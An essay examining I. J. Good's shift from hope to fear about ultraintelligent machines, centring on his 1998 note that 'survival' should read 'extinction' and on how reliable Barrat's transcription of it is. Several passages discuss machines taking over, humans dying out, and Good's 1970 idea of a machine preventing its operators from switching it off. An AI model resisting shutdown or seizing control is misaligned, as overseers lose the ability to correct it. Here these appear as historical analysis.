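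Good's cautious wording, "cannot be ruled out", is a little weaker than lukeprog's summary that people "may need to" design the superintelligence first. The paper is also associated with a bolder claim, that an ultraintelligent machine should be able to infer ethical systems for itself and that this is one reason not to fear it. If Good wrote that, it is the strongest published sign that he remained hopeful after 1970. But the claim is unconfirmed and does not appear in the lines lukeprog quotes. Those lines show only that he was still willing to consider building the machine before people knew how to make it good.

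### The conversation with Banks

When Good talked to Banks in December 1993, he did not mention his forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which then had seven years left. He recalled that when he wrote the 1965 paper, he had thought neural networks as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine. He said brains used both methods, since they combine a parallel architecture with language and reasoning, so people could learn "from our brains as well as with them". Evolution, he said, did not have to choose between two methods when a compromise worked better. He used the term "Occam's lobotomy" for oversimplifying a complex system such as a brain.

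He added that his radio-linked neurons could learn if the strength of each signal rose or fell with how much the transmitters and receivers were used. His remarks covered how to build the machine, but not whether it would save people or replace them. Banks did not ask about this and moved on to Good's job at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

The only ban on a technology that came up was ancient. Good said that the Pythagoreans had suppressed their discovery of irrational numbers, which he called one of the earliest cases of a ban on new technology, and added that he supposed they were fundamentalists. This joke is not evidence of a policy on intelligent machines.

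Near the end of the conversation, Good named two subjects he still wanted to work on: his numerical patterns in particle masses, and a measure of how necessary or sufficient one event is for a later one, which he wanted to apply to legal responsibility. He did not name ultraintelligent machines. The published text refers to a review he wrote in June 1995, so somebody revised it well after the conversation. If Good did so himself, he had a second chance to add a warning.

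Some more invented figures illustrate how much this silence might count as evidence. Suppose Good had a 30 per cent chance of raising the danger in such an interview if he was worried, and a 5 per cent chance if he was not. The probability of silence is then 0.70 if he was worried and 0.95 if he was not. The Bayes factor is about 0.74, a little over one deciban against his being worried. It would lower an even chance that he was worried to about 42 per cent.

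Somewhat different figures would not change the result much. Banks was interviewing a statistician for a statistics journal, and the ultraintelligent machine came up in a single answer. The interview is weak evidence that Good was untroubled in the mid-1990s, and it does not suggest that he had already changed his mind.

### Drift or sudden change?

The surviving quotations suggest that Good's 1982 paper was less gloomy than his 1970 one, which is evidence against a steady drift from hope to fear. But they are too short to establish his mood in either year. He may have changed his mind suddenly, but the evidence here doesn't show when. He could have settled on his view at any time between 1982 and 1998, or gone back and forth.

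Good's view looks mixed throughout. By 1970 he had already imagined a machine taking over, people losing their purpose and the human race dying out. He had also given a reason why the most obvious safeguard might fail. He could still have hope, because he had not called these outcomes the most likely. His suspicion that the machine would lead to human extinction first appears in the 1998 biography.

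In order of date, the statements run as follows.

| Date | Occasion | Hopeful | Fearful | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* | Human survival depends on building the machine early | The sign of its value is uncertain, and people may become redundant | Original paper by Good |
| 1970 | *Some future social repercussions of computers*, abstract | The machine has promise; computers may help nations keep the peace | An association should deal with the dangers | Original abstract by Good |
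| 1970 | The same paper, main text | The repercussions may be good | The machine may prevent people from switching it off; people may become extinct | Quotations in lukeprog |
| 1982 | "Ethical Machines" | The machine might solve the problems of philosophy | None in the quoted lines | Quotation in lukeprog |
| 1993, published 1996 | Interview on his life and work | None about the machine's effect on humanity | None | Original interview by Banks |
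| 1998 | Biography for the IEEE award | None in the reported change of mind | He suspects that "survival" should read "extinction" | Barrat's excerpt on Gizmodo |

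## What does the 1998 note say, and which earlier claims does it withdraw?

In 1998 Good explicitly withdrew only one claim, that people need an ultraintelligent machine to survive, and he hedged the withdrawal with the verb "suspects". By implication he also gave up hope that people could keep such machines under control. He did not withdraw his belief that somebody could build one, or that an intelligence explosion would follow. The evidence is the 1998 note, five sentences that Barrat published from the third-person biography Good supplied for his IEEE award.

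### What Good wrote

Good begins by naming the 1965 paper and quoting its opening line about survival. In quoting Good, Barrat added a few explanatory words in brackets and marked only one cut, between the paper's date and the verb "began".

"Those were his words during the Cold War", Good goes on. He may only have been giving the date, as people say "before the war". Or he may have been explaining that human survival looked precarious then and a very clever machine looked like a way out. If so, Good himself supports Barrat's guess that the arms race was behind the 1965 sentence. But the passing of that danger accounts for only half of the change, since it would explain why people no longer need the machine but not why the machine would kill them.

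Good then suspects that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction". He thinks international competition makes it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Referring to himself in the third person, he adds, "He thinks we are lemmings", relying on the popular but false belief that lemmings follow one another over cliffs.

The passage ends by reporting that Good "said also" that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". The switch from "thinks" to "said" suggests that he was quoting himself, and the same sentence, with a "But" in front, appears near the start of his 1965 paper. There it follows his question about what principles the later machines would devise. He had just predicted that the first machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, so "in his own image" meant that its designers would imitate the brain. The sentence echoes Genesis, but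 it is about engineering and is not evidence that he changed his mind.

The sentence about man making the machine in his own image sounds darker after the remark about lemmings. If people are foolish and quarrelsome, a machine made in their image might be too. Good may have repeated the sentence for that reason, but he didn't say so, and he may just have liked it.

### Changing one word

With the new word in place, the opening of the 1965 paper becomes "The extinction of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Taken literally, this makes the machine's early construction necessary for extinction but not sufficient, just as a fire needs oxygen but oxygen alone doesn't start one. The sentence therefore implies that wars, plagues and asteroids could never wipe out humanity unless someone built the machine too soon. It doesn't imply that the machine would kill anyone.

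Good can hardly have meant that. The natural reading is that the machine would probably bring about extinction, which turns the relation round.

| Sentence | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| The 1965 opening | Without the early machine, people die out |
| The altered opening, taken literally | Without the early machine, people do not die out |
| The altered opening, as readers naturally take it | With the early machine, people probably die out |

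The 1965 opening and the natural reading of the altered one do not contradict each other. If both were true, people would be doomed without the machine and probably doomed with it. Good could therefore fear extinction and still believe that people need the machine. He withdraws that claim by suggesting that one word should *replace* the other. His comparison of people to lemmings also supports this, because a lemming is safe if it keeps away from the cliff.

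"Depends on" also has a looser sense, as when the result of a match depends on the goalkeeper. If the machine determines the outcome, then survival and extinction both depend on it, and replacing "survival" with "extinction" only changes which one Good expected. This reading fits his 1965 remark that the machine's value could be positive or negative. It also makes the change look smaller, since he would still have believed that both outcomes were possible and that the machine would determine which occurred.

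The substitution keeps the word "early", so the altered sentence suggests that a machine built later might be safe. That is a sensible position, since people in a hurry take less care, and competition is a reason to hurry. But Good was changing a single word in his best-known line for effect, so it would be rash to assume he had reconsidered each word he kept. His argument is in the sentence about competition.

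### The argument from competition

Good's whole argument is that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over". He does not say what the countries are competing for, or why competition would make a takeover impossible to prevent. At least two explanations would fit what he wrote.

One is a race to build the machine. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to build one. The invented numbers below show how much one country values each outcome if the machines stay under control.

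| | The other country refrains | The other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| **This country refrains** | 3 | 1 |
| **This country builds** | 4 | 2 |

Building is better for this country whatever the other does, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if the other refrains and 2 rather than 1 if the other builds. The other country reasons the same way, so both build and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had if both had refrained. This can happen even if neither government is stupid or wicked.

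Now suppose that building carries a chance *r* of killing everyone in both countries, an outcome worth 0, and that a second machine adds nothing to the risk. If the other country refrains, building is worth 4(1 − *r*), which beats 3 only if *r* is below one quarter. If the other country builds, building is worth 2(1 − *r*) and refraining is worth 1 − *r*, so building is better unless disaster is certain. At a risk of 20 per cent, each country still does better by building whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both refrained. At 50 per cent, each would rather refrain if it could rely on the other to do the same.

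The race is therefore hardest to stop when the danger is modest, or when governments believe it is. If they all knew that the machine would very likely kill everyone, they would have a strong motive to reach an agreement and keep to it, and only distrust would stand in the way. So competition alone is not enough to justify "cannot". Countries must also be unable to check on one another, or they must underestimate the risk. The lemmings sentence could support the second condition, although the image is awkward for a race, since competitors run to get there first and the lemmings of legend run because the others do.

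The other way to fill in the argument starts after the machines exist. A country that lets a machine run its economy or its defences may outdo one that requires human approval for every decision, so the cautious country has to give machines more control or fall behind. Cade had given much the same warning in 1966. This version fits Good's wording better, because he wrote that people could not prevent the machines from *taking over*, and left open whether they could prevent anyone from building them. People would also give up control a little at a time, each time for a good reason, so the machines would not have to seize it.

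In 1962, Good thought that an American and a Russian machine would avoid a conflict by joining together, and he welcomed the prospect. By 1998 he no longer expected rivalry to end so conveniently. The event he had in mind in 1998 may even have been similar to this merger, since two machines that merge and open a route to world government have arguably taken over already.

### Taking over and dying out

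Machines could take control without people becoming extinct. People might live comfortably, miserably, or as something like pets. In a 1951 passage that lukeprog quotes, Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip people's "feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He did not write in the quoted lines that people would die. Good knew the difference between takeover and extinction, because in 1970 he had described a society in which people first became redundant and only ultimately extinct.

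His verbs in the note also differ. He "thinks" that people cannot prevent a takeover, but he only "suspects" that extinction is the right word. These views are consistent. If, for example, he put the chance of a takeover at 90 per cent and the chance that people would then die out at 50 per cent, the chance that machines would end the human race would be 45 per cent. He could reasonably call that a suspicion even if he was nearly sure about the takeover.

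These percentages are invented too, because Good gave none. He also gave no date, although in 1962 he had guessed a year and a price. In 1970 he had explained in some detail how a machine might choose its own operators and deal with its critics, but in the note he doesn't explain how takeover would lead to extinction. The published sentences are compatible with machines killing people deliberately, using up what people need to live, or leaving them with so little to do that they stop having children.

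Barrat's interpretation is that he and Good "both believed the intelligence explosion wouldn't end well". "Believed" is stronger than "suspects", but "wouldn't end well" is much weaker than "extinction", and someone who thinks nobody can stop the machines from taking over could probably accept the weaker phrase. The New Statesman (2023) went further, saying that Good had "radically altered his stance". It then quoted the verb "suspects", so readers could see that the new stance was tentative, but it left out the clause about the Cold War.

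### Five claims compared

The survival sentence is only one part of what Good argued in 1965. It helps to separate five claims, because someone could give up any one and keep most of the others.

| Claim | The 1965 paper | The 1998 note |
|---|---|---|
| People can build an ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not within the twentieth century | Good seems to assume it, without a date |
| An intelligence explosion will follow | "Unquestionably" | Good does not mention it |
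| People need the machine to survive | Good asserts it in the opening line | He suspects that the line should refer to extinction |
| People can keep the machine docile | A condition of the machine's being the last invention people need make | He thinks that people cannot prevent a takeover |
| People could decline to build it | He urges early construction, which treats the timing as a choice | He does not address it directly, but competition makes it look doubtful |

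Good seems to have kept believing that people could build the machine. By 1998 his guess of 1978 had proved wrong, and his forecast for the twentieth century, which Vinge reprinted in *Technological Singularity*, had less than three years to run. But he had responded to an earlier missed date by wishing it were later. In the novel of *2001*, Arthur C. Clarke credited Good and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky with showing in the 1980s how to grow artificial brains. According to a 1995 profile by the IEEE Computer Society, Good later wished that Clarke had said the 1990s. His worry in 1998 about machines taking over also suggests that he still thought people could build them.

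Whether Good withdrew his claim about the intelligence explosion is harder to settle. Barrat reports Pendleton as saying that Good "had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion", but Good doesn't retract the idea in the five sentences. Barrat paraphrases her remark, which answered a two-part question about whether Good ever discussed the explosion and whether a computer could save the world again. She may have been answering the second part. She may also have used "the intelligence explosion" as a name for the whole subject, as Barrat does when he writes that it wouldn't end well. Either explanation is more likely than that Good had come to doubt the reasoning behind the explosion and left this out of the passage in which he corrected himself.

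The 1998 note is only weak evidence that Good still expected an intelligence explosion, and it is no evidence against one. The argument from competition works with or without an explosion. A takeover is easier to imagine if machines rapidly become far cleverer than people, but it could also happen gradually, if competing countries handed more and more decisions to machines only slightly better than their officials.

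Good did not mention the docility proviso in the five sentences, but they suggest that he had changed his mind about it. Strictly speaking, he had nothing to take back, because in 1965 he had made docility a condition without asserting that the machine *would* be docile. But his forecast for the twentieth century, taken literally, committed him to thinking the condition more likely than not to hold, and in 1998 he thought that people could not prevent a takeover. Docile machines might conceivably take over if people asked them to, but people don't usually say they are unable to prevent something they have asked for. This reversal matters more than replacing "survival" with "extinction", because if people cannot control the machine, the 1965 case for building it loses its support, whatever happens to people afterwards.

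The 1965 opening makes little sense as advice unless people have some say in when the machine arrives, and Good seems to have lost confidence that they do. If no country can risk holding back, it hardly matters whether humanity as a whole would be wiser not to build the machine. The word "lemmings" complicates this a little, because it is a reproach, and people don't normally reproach one another for what they cannot help. Perhaps he thought that people could in principle stop but wouldn't. He proposed nothing to prevent the outcome, not even the association he had wanted in 1970.

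### Why Good may have changed his mind

Good's only reason in the note for expecting a takeover is international competition. That does not explain why he held this view in 1998 but not in 1965. Countries were competing at least as fiercely in 1963, when he drafted the paper while working for a defence institute. At some point he must have changed his mind about how competition would affect the control of machines, but he did not record when or why, so any further explanation is conjecture.

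The end of the Cold War is the conjecture with some basis in Good's words, since he mentions the war. It would explain why he no longer thought the machine necessary, but it doesn't explain his fear well. The rivalry between America and Russia was much less intense in 1998 than when he wrote the paper, so if nothing else had changed, he should have worried less about competition. To worry more, he would have needed to notice that the competition outlived the Cold War, perhaps with more countries taking part.

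Good could also have learned something from the passage of time. He had written that survival depended on building the machine early, yet thirty-three years later humanity had survived without it. Suppose that in 1965 he had compared two hypotheses, one putting the yearly risk of extinction without the machine at 3 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent. The chance of surviving thirty-three years is about 37 per cent on the higher-risk hypothesis and 97 per cent on the lower-risk one. Survival is therefore evidence of a little over four decibans against the higher-risk hypothesis, enough to turn even odds into about five to two against. Philosophers dispute how far survivors may treat their own survival as evidence, since nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. This too would explain only why the machine had come to seem less necessary.

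The note's date is the main reason to connect it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, about a year before the award. Good had talked about chess machines with Turing in 1941 and published a five-year plan for automatic chess in 1968, so the result must have interested him. But a machine that excels only at chess is not ultraintelligent in his sense. In two paragraphs of his acceptance speech for the award, reproduced by the Chessprogramming wiki, he recalled asking in 1951, as a joke, whether a computer's monitoring tubes were meant to display chess positions. He added that the question was "no longer at all facetious". He sounds amused there, and he doesn't connect chess machines with machines taking over.

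Old age explains even less. Good was eighty-one until December 1998, though Barrat, who gives the wrong birth year, says he was eighty-two. Some people grow gloomier with age, and some feel freer to say what they have long thought, but there is no sign that Good's mind was failing. The wiki lists a 1998 article by him on randomised chess and a 2000 paper on how Turing had anticipated a later statistical method while working on the naval Enigma.

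## How did the note become known, and can it be checked?

The known wording of the 1998 note comes from a single copy, which Pendleton gave Barrat in Blacksburg after Good's death. Neither Barrat's published excerpt nor the IEEE and Virginia Tech pages about Good include a facsimile or a full transcript, so readers have to rely on Barrat's transcription. But it should be possible to check the note, because Barrat says Good submitted it for his award. If so, the IEEE Computer Society once had a copy that Barrat never handled.

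### The path of the document

Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind, but said she would have to look through Good's papers before she could say more. On Barrat's last day in town, she remembered that Good had been asked for a biography as part of his acceptance speech for the 1998 award. He had submitted one, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. She included a copy with other papers Barrat had requested, and he read it before driving north.

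Barrat saw the wording of that copy himself. He has no first-hand knowledge of the award, so what he writes about the request, the submission and the ceremony presumably comes from Pendleton, though he doesn't attribute it sentence by sentence. He doesn't report whether she attended the ceremony. If she didn't, somebody must have told her that nobody read the biography out. She is probably a better witness to the submission, because posting Good's papers was part of her job. She told Barrat that the first time she did it, Good supervised the envelope, the seal and the stamp. If she posted the biography too, she knew for certain that it was sent.

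Other parts of the story are guesses. Barrat writes "Probably only Pendleton knew it existed" right after reporting that Good had submitted it, but someone at the society presumably opened the envelope, even if they filed the contents unread. Barrat also describes the biography's account of Good's work with Turing as "probably never before seen". That text may have been new, but Good had told the story before. Zabell's list of his earlier disclosures about Bletchley Park includes a lecture in 1976, a statistical paper in 1979, a book chapter in 1993 and the interview with Banks. Barrat calls his find "a message in a bottle", and both guesses make it sound rarer than it may have been. They don't affect the quotation, but a reader who believes them has little reason to look for another copy.

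Barrat also doesn't say whether the copy was typed or handwritten, whether it had a date or a signature, or whether it was a draft. The last question matters most, because Good might have cut the sentences about extinction before submitting the biography, in which case the society's copy, if it turned up, would lack them. The date may rest only on Pendleton's memory of the occasion. The text supports it a little, since Good refers to his "words during the Cold War" and so was presumably writing after it ended.

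The order of events counts slightly in the note's favour. Pendleton told Barrat about Good's change of mind before she went to the papers, so she knew of it before she found the page that confirmed it. However, she may have known only because she had once read or typed this biography. In that case, her memory and the document would be a single source for what Good thought, although her memory would still help to show that the document was in his files before Barrat's enquiries.

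### Barrat's mistakes

Barrat's chapter contains errors besides the wrong birth year, hut number and age. The table compares some of his other statements with better-documented versions.

| Barrat's excerpt | Better-documented version | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the codes of all the Axis powers in Good's hut | Work on the German naval Enigma | Zabell |
| Colossus as the last in a line of machines for finding Enigma settings | Colossus attacked Tunny, a separate cipher for teleprinter traffic | Zabell |
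| Evaluation of the Perceptron for IBM in 1960 | 1958/59 | IEEE Computer Society |
| Only one return to Britain after 1967, in 1983 | Good also lectured at Teddington, near London, on 28 April 1976 | Zabell |

Barrat makes a similar mistake about Turing. He writes that Turing was at the National Physical Laboratory when a burglary led to his prosecution, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Turing moved to Manchester University in 1948, four years before his conviction.

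The wrong age probably came from the wrong birth year, since subtracting 1915 from 1967 gives fifty-two. The excerpt also has the information needed to correct the birth year. Barrat reports that Good died at ninety-two, but someone born in 1915 would have been at least ninety-three when Good died in April 2009.

Most of the errors are in the background narrative, where a writer gathers facts from several places and puts them in his own words, which can change their meaning. The IEEE Computer Society's older profile of Good includes a remark about Colossus, apparently supplied by Good, that he produced "more than half the theory for its use". Barrat writes that Good created half the theory "behind the Colossus", which sounds like a share in the design. The remark in the profile names Newman and the engineer T. H. Flowers as the principal designers.

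Barrat's slips are a good reason to check anything he tells in his own words, but a much weaker reason to doubt the quotation, for which he only had to copy five sentences from a page. A careless copyist may drop a word or get a date wrong, but to produce the reversal by accident Barrat would have had to misread both "extinction" and the reference to lemmings. He also had good reason to check the passage, because the whole chapter depends on it.

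The mistake about Good's visits to Britain is more troubling, because it may have come from Pendleton, who travelled with him in 1983. But she had started working for him only in 1980, so she may never have heard about the Teddington lecture. By the time of the award she had known him for eighteen years, so she was not relying on hearsay about his life before they met, although she could still have misremembered details of the ceremony.

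Readers can test Barrat's copying on passages whose originals survive. His version of the definition of an ultraintelligent machine matches the 1965 paper, and he marks the cut where he first stops before the docility proviso. But accurate copying doesn't guarantee a fair selection. He left out the remark about the human race becoming redundant, which readers can discover by checking the 1965 paper. Without the full biography, they can't tell what came immediately before or after the published passage, and a neighbouring sentence could make Good sound more or less earnest.

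A hyphen may be further evidence that Barrat copied the note from a separate document. Good's 1965 paper has "ultra-intelligent" in its opening sentence but "ultraintelligent" in the definition that follows. Barrat omits the hyphen when he quotes the opening sentence from the paper but includes it when he quotes it from the note. This would make sense if Good had reproduced his own sentence exactly in the note. The evidence is thin because the online version of Barrat's chapter also contains "al-most" and "under-graduate", evidently with line-end hyphens left over from the printed book, and the hyphen in the note could be another of these.

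Slips like Barrat's are common in other writing about Good. Virginia Tech's obituary places Newman in Hut 8 with Turing, though he ran a different section. It also says Good went to Hollywood in 1967 to advise Kubrick, but the photograph that Banks printed shows Good at the English studios where Kubrick made the film. These errors don't suggest that the university invented the quotations in its other pages about him.

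### The speech and the biography

Good also wrote an acceptance speech for the award, and parts of it became public independently of Barrat. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes two paragraphs, which it credits to "Excerpts from Acceptance Speech" on a website about the Atlas Computer Laboratory. In them, besides making the joke about displaying chess positions, Good recalled writing to Turing on 16 September and 3 October 1948 about resonance circuits in the brain, which he thought might help it notice analogies. In a postscript he had discussed chess machines and defined a forced variation, a line of play in which the moves are compelled. He said he had taken it for granted that a program must distinguish settled positions from unsettled ones. He then pointed out that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published his paper on chess in 1950.

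The Turing Digital Archive lists copies of letters between Good and Turing from 25 July, about 28 July and 18 September 1948. Their subjects include the number of neurons in the brain, machine intelligence and a chess-playing machine. The last is dated two days after one of the letters Good mentioned, so it may be Turing's reply. Although Good got the month of his own transfer at Bletchley wrong, his dates for the letters fit the surviving papers well, fifty years on. He may have had his side of the correspondence in front of him.

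The archive's entry also gives a decent account of provenance. The cataloguer recorded that these were typed and handwritten copies belonging to Mrs Turing, noted where the collection held duplicates, and stated that the A. M. Turing Trust had assembled the material. From this, a historian can judge how far removed the copies are from the original letters. For the 1998 note, Barrat names the person who gave him the copy but provides very little else about its provenance.

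The speech and the biography are probably two texts, since Good wrote the speech extracts in the first person and the published sentences of the biography in the third. Barrat thought the third person playful, and Good may well have enjoyed it, but he could also have been following convention. Organisers often ask for a short biography so that someone else can introduce the speaker, and people usually write these in the third person.

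However, Barrat says Good had to supply the biography "as part of his acceptance speech," so there may have been a single document with two parts. In a blog post about Good, Virginia Tech's Special Collections department quotes two remarks from a speech he gave in 1998. They concern the statistical attack on the naval Enigma, which he described as "invented mainly by Turing" and as the first notable example of sequential analysis, in which one weighs each piece of evidence as it arrives and stops when there is enough to decide. The post doesn't name the occasion, but if this was the acceptance speech, both it and the biography Barrat describes dealt with Good's wartime work under Turing, which would also fit a single document.

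If Good sent the two texts together, whoever supplied the speech to the Atlas website may also have had the biography, which would give searchers another place to look besides the society's files and Pendleton's. The extracts on the wiki can't show whether Good mentioned extinction in the speech, because they are only two paragraphs that a chess site took from a page that was already a selection. A chess site would naturally choose the parts about chess.

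### Archives, obituaries and silence

The best place to find a second copy would be the IEEE Computer Society's file on the 1998 award, if anyone kept it. The society had detailed biographical material, since the career summary on its award page dates Good's appointment as University Distinguished Professor to 19 November 1969 and his honorary membership of the International Statistical Institute to 16 November 1990. Such exact dates look like they came from a curriculum vitae that Good kept himself. But apart from the award, the latest date is from 1990, so the summary is more likely to come from an older document than from a biography he wrote in 1998.

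The IEEE Computer Society's older profile could easily mislead someone looking for the note, because it too is a third-person biography that includes Good's own remarks. For instance, after the claim that he rediscovered irrational numbers at nine and mathematical induction at thirteen, he comments that he "cannot legally prove these two statements but they are true". So he had added playful comments to his own biography before. The profile praises his 1962 predictions about the speed and size of computers and doesn't mention machines taking over, but it predates the award by about three years, so it couldn't have reported a change of mind that he first recorded in 1998. The society's award page has a passage in nearly the same words as the profile, which suggests that one drew on the other or that both drew on the same source, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

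Good's speech may also have appeared in print. In *Events & Sightings*, a news column for historians of computing, Croarken and Ensmenger reproduced the speech that the computer scientist Per Brinch Hansen gave when he received the same award in May 2002. An issue from 1998 or 1999 might contain Good's speech, though a report of the ceremony is less likely to include a biography that nobody read aloud.

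Virginia Tech lists among Good's papers thirty-six bound volumes of articles and reviews, some correspondence, and a group of partly-baked ideas, many of which other people had sent him. The collection also includes a videotape of Good and Donald Michie, his closest wartime collaborator, marking fifty years since their work at Bletchley Park. The collection's number, Ms1982-018, suggests that the library opened it in 1982, long before the award. The videotape must date from the 1990s or so, so the library kept adding material. The correspondence would be a sensible place to look for the biography, although Pendleton may have kept it with the papers she still had.

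The archivist who wrote the post had evidently read Barrat's book, because the post takes a figure about the Enigma from it. The post quotes the 1965 definition, including its proviso about docility, but doesn't mention that Good changed his mind. If the staff had known that the library held the document behind the book's most surprising passage, the post would have been a natural place to announce it, so they probably hadn't identified a copy yet. The inference isn't strong, because the post was meant to introduce Good to people who had seen *The Imitation Game*, the 2014 film about Turing.

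Good kept careful lists of his work, which offer another possible check. According to the IEEE Computer Society, he numbered his publications and skipped the numbers from 1901 to 2000 so that nobody would mistake them for years. His list of shorter publications had reached 2,278 items by June 2003, and the Chessprogramming wiki links to a version from that August in Holtzman's part of the statistics department's website. An unpublished biography might not qualify for the list, but if his speech was printed, Good could have entered it with a note of where it appeared.

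The obituaries provide almost no evidence about whether the note is genuine. Virginia Tech's doesn't mention ultraintelligent machines, and an extract from the one in *The Times*, also on the chess wiki, mentions Good's interest in artificial intelligence only in connection with chess and philosophy. Newspapers would have left the note out whether it never existed or was genuine but unknown outside Good's circle in 2009, so its absence is about equally likely in both cases.

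Zabell's silence is a little more informative. His 2023 article is about Good's wartime statistics, so he had no need to discuss human extinction, but he would have wanted the unfamiliar account of Bletchley Park in Good's own words that Barrat says the biography included. His list of the highlights of Good's gradual disclosures from 1976 onwards includes nothing from 1998, and he doesn't thank Pendleton or Holtzman for help. He probably never saw the biography, which suggests that copies were still hard to find ten years after Barrat's book.

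Virginia Tech's post describes Good's interview with *Omni* in January 1979 as covering precognition, climate control and extraterrestrials before turning to the consequences of intelligent and ultraintelligent machines. The interview could show whether Good already talked in public the way he wrote in 1998, but it can't confirm what he wrote then.

Pendleton and Holtzman could help most. Neither the obituary nor Zabell's article quotes either of them on the subject, and Barrat is the only one of these writers who reports talking to Pendleton about the note. She could say whether her copy was a draft and whether she sent off the final version herself. If she or Holtzman remembered Good talking about the danger in his last years, that would be evidence about his opinion that didn't depend on the document.

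### Weighing copies and repetitions

Good spent much of his career studying how to add up evidence correctly. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, Good (1979) recommended the deciban, a unit for the weight of evidence, for general use. He thought a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change people could perceive by intuition, and he hoped the unit would improve the judgements of "doctors, lawyers and other citizens".

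His measure shows why repetition is such poor evidence. Let H be the claim that the sentences Barrat printed stand in a biography that Good wrote in 1998. Let E be Barrat's excerpt and F some further piece of evidence. The total weight is the weight of E plus the weight of F *given E*:

W(H : E and F) = W(H : E) + W(H : F given E).

The last term is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, like those used in Hut 8, except that both probabilities are conditional on Barrat having published his excerpt. F can add evidence only if these two probabilities differ.

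Suppose, then, that a reader starts with even odds on H. All the percentages in this table are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Weight in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat prints the passage | 50% | 5% | +10 |
| Ten writers repeat it from his book | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| A search of the award file finds a matching biography | 20% | 0.02% | +30 |
| The same search finds nothing | 80% | 99.98% | −1 |

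Barrat's excerpt raises the odds of H from even to 10 to 1. The ten repetitions don't change the odds, because writers who rely on his book would repeat the passage just as readily if he had got it wrong. A reader who mistakenly gave each repetition the same ten decibans as Barrat's excerpt would add 100 decibans and arrive at odds of 100 billion to 1. A matching biography in the award file would raise the odds from 10 to 1 to 10,000 to 1, because it would be very hard to explain if H were false.

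An unsuccessful search lowers the odds only from ten to one to about eight to one, because organisations throw away old paperwork. If the society had kept 95 per cent of such documents, however, finding nothing would lower the odds by about thirteen decibans, to two to one against the claim. Anyone who reports an unsuccessful search therefore also needs to report how complete the files were.

Good explained that Turing had used the expected weight of evidence to judge a method before trying it. The same calculation can help to decide where to look for the note. If H is true, the search has a 20 per cent chance of gaining thirty decibans and an 80 per cent chance of losing about one, so the expected gain is about five. Another ten articles based on Barrat's book have an expected gain of zero. Searching is therefore a better use of a researcher's time than collecting more repetitions, even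 though the search will probably fail.

What a copy could prove also depends on where it came from. If a library had received its copy from Pendleton after 2013, a researcher could use it to check Barrat's transcription, but it would provide no new evidence about whether Good had submitted the biography. A copy that had been in the society's award file since 1998 could settle both points, and would also show whether Good had cut anything from Pendleton's version before sending it.

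Codebreakers in Hut 8 routinely found messages with a common origin. They laid one message under another and counted the places where the letters matched. Zabell gives the match rate as about 1 place in 17 for two naval messages enciphered at the same machine setting, and 1 in 26 for unrelated messages. Each match therefore counted about 1.8 decibans in favour of a common setting, and each mismatch about 0.1 decibans against it. Turing scored runs of matching letters separately, because a long run is far stronger evidence than the same number of scattered matches.

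The same idea applies to later accounts of Good's change of mind. If an article quotes his sentences with Barrat's ellipsis and bracketed words in the same places, its author almost certainly took them from Barrat, directly or through someone else. A version that includes the words Barrat left out would be much more interesting, because the writer must have found them somewhere.

### Four grades

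The note very likely exists, or existed when Barrat visited Blacksburg. He names the person who gave it to him, and she was alive and well placed to object if he had made it up. The award is on public record, and a third-person biography suits the occasion and Good's sense of humour. The note's last published sentence repeats a line from early in the 1965 paper that most people who quote the paper leave out. Good might well have repeated it when recalling his own work. Barrat had the paper too, so this detail doesn't rule out invention, but inventing the note would have required much trouble and a willingness to attribute invented statements to a living witness. The claim that Good submitted the biography is less certain, because it depends on Pendleton's memory.

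The accuracy of the quotation is slightly less certain. Even if Barrat dropped a word or changed a hyphen, he probably kept Good's meaning, since the sentences about extinction, competition and lemmings all support the same reading. The one marked cut probably removed nothing important. The greater risk is that Good qualified the passage in a sentence that Barrat didn't print.

Good more likely than not meant the passage seriously, though this is harder to judge. He gave a reason, international competition, which he didn't need for a joke. In 1970 he had also described machines taking over and people dying out, and the evidence for that doesn't come from Barrat. Pendleton, who knew his humour as well as anyone, remembered the note as a change of mind. The lemmings, the playful form and Good's lifelong fondness for startling remarks are reasons to doubt that he was serious. He may also have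 written the passage quickly, as one lively paragraph in a piece of paperwork, without expecting anyone to study the wording.

There is hardly any evidence that the view lasted. Good lived for more than ten years after the award. Pendleton's remark that he had changed his mind suggests that she never heard him change it back, but she may have been remembering only the biography. Zabell quotes a 2006 reminiscence in which Good took pride in having helped save much of the world "from heinous tyranny", but Good was writing about codebreaking, not the future of machines. A letter about the future of machines from his last decade would be better evidence of whether the view lasted than a facsimile of the note.

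## How has the change of mind been retold since 2013?

Since 2013, people have retold Good's change of mind in an encyclopedia, a college course, a mailing list and a guide to artificial intelligence. They mostly kept the word "extinction", often left out his hedge or the reason he gave, and added no fact about the 1998 note that Barrat hadn't already published. Other writers went on quoting the 1965 paper without mentioning that Good had changed his mind.

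### Barrat's U-turn

Barrat tells the story as a discovery. He writes that he had always grouped Good with "optimists like Ray Kurzweil", the inventor and futurist, because Good had seen machines "save" the world in wartime and had said human survival depended on another machine. At the end of the chapter, Barrat reads Good's note in his car outside a data centre. He introduces the five sentences as a "late-in-the-game U-turn" and afterwards calls them "a footnote that turned everything around".

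Good's change of mind was not quite a U-turn, because he had not been firmly optimistic before. In his Perceptron lecture, he left open whether ultraintelligent machines would bring Utopia or extermination. Earlier in the chapter, Barrat writes that Good knew such machines "could blow up in our faces". The chapter therefore describes Good as more divided than its ending suggests.

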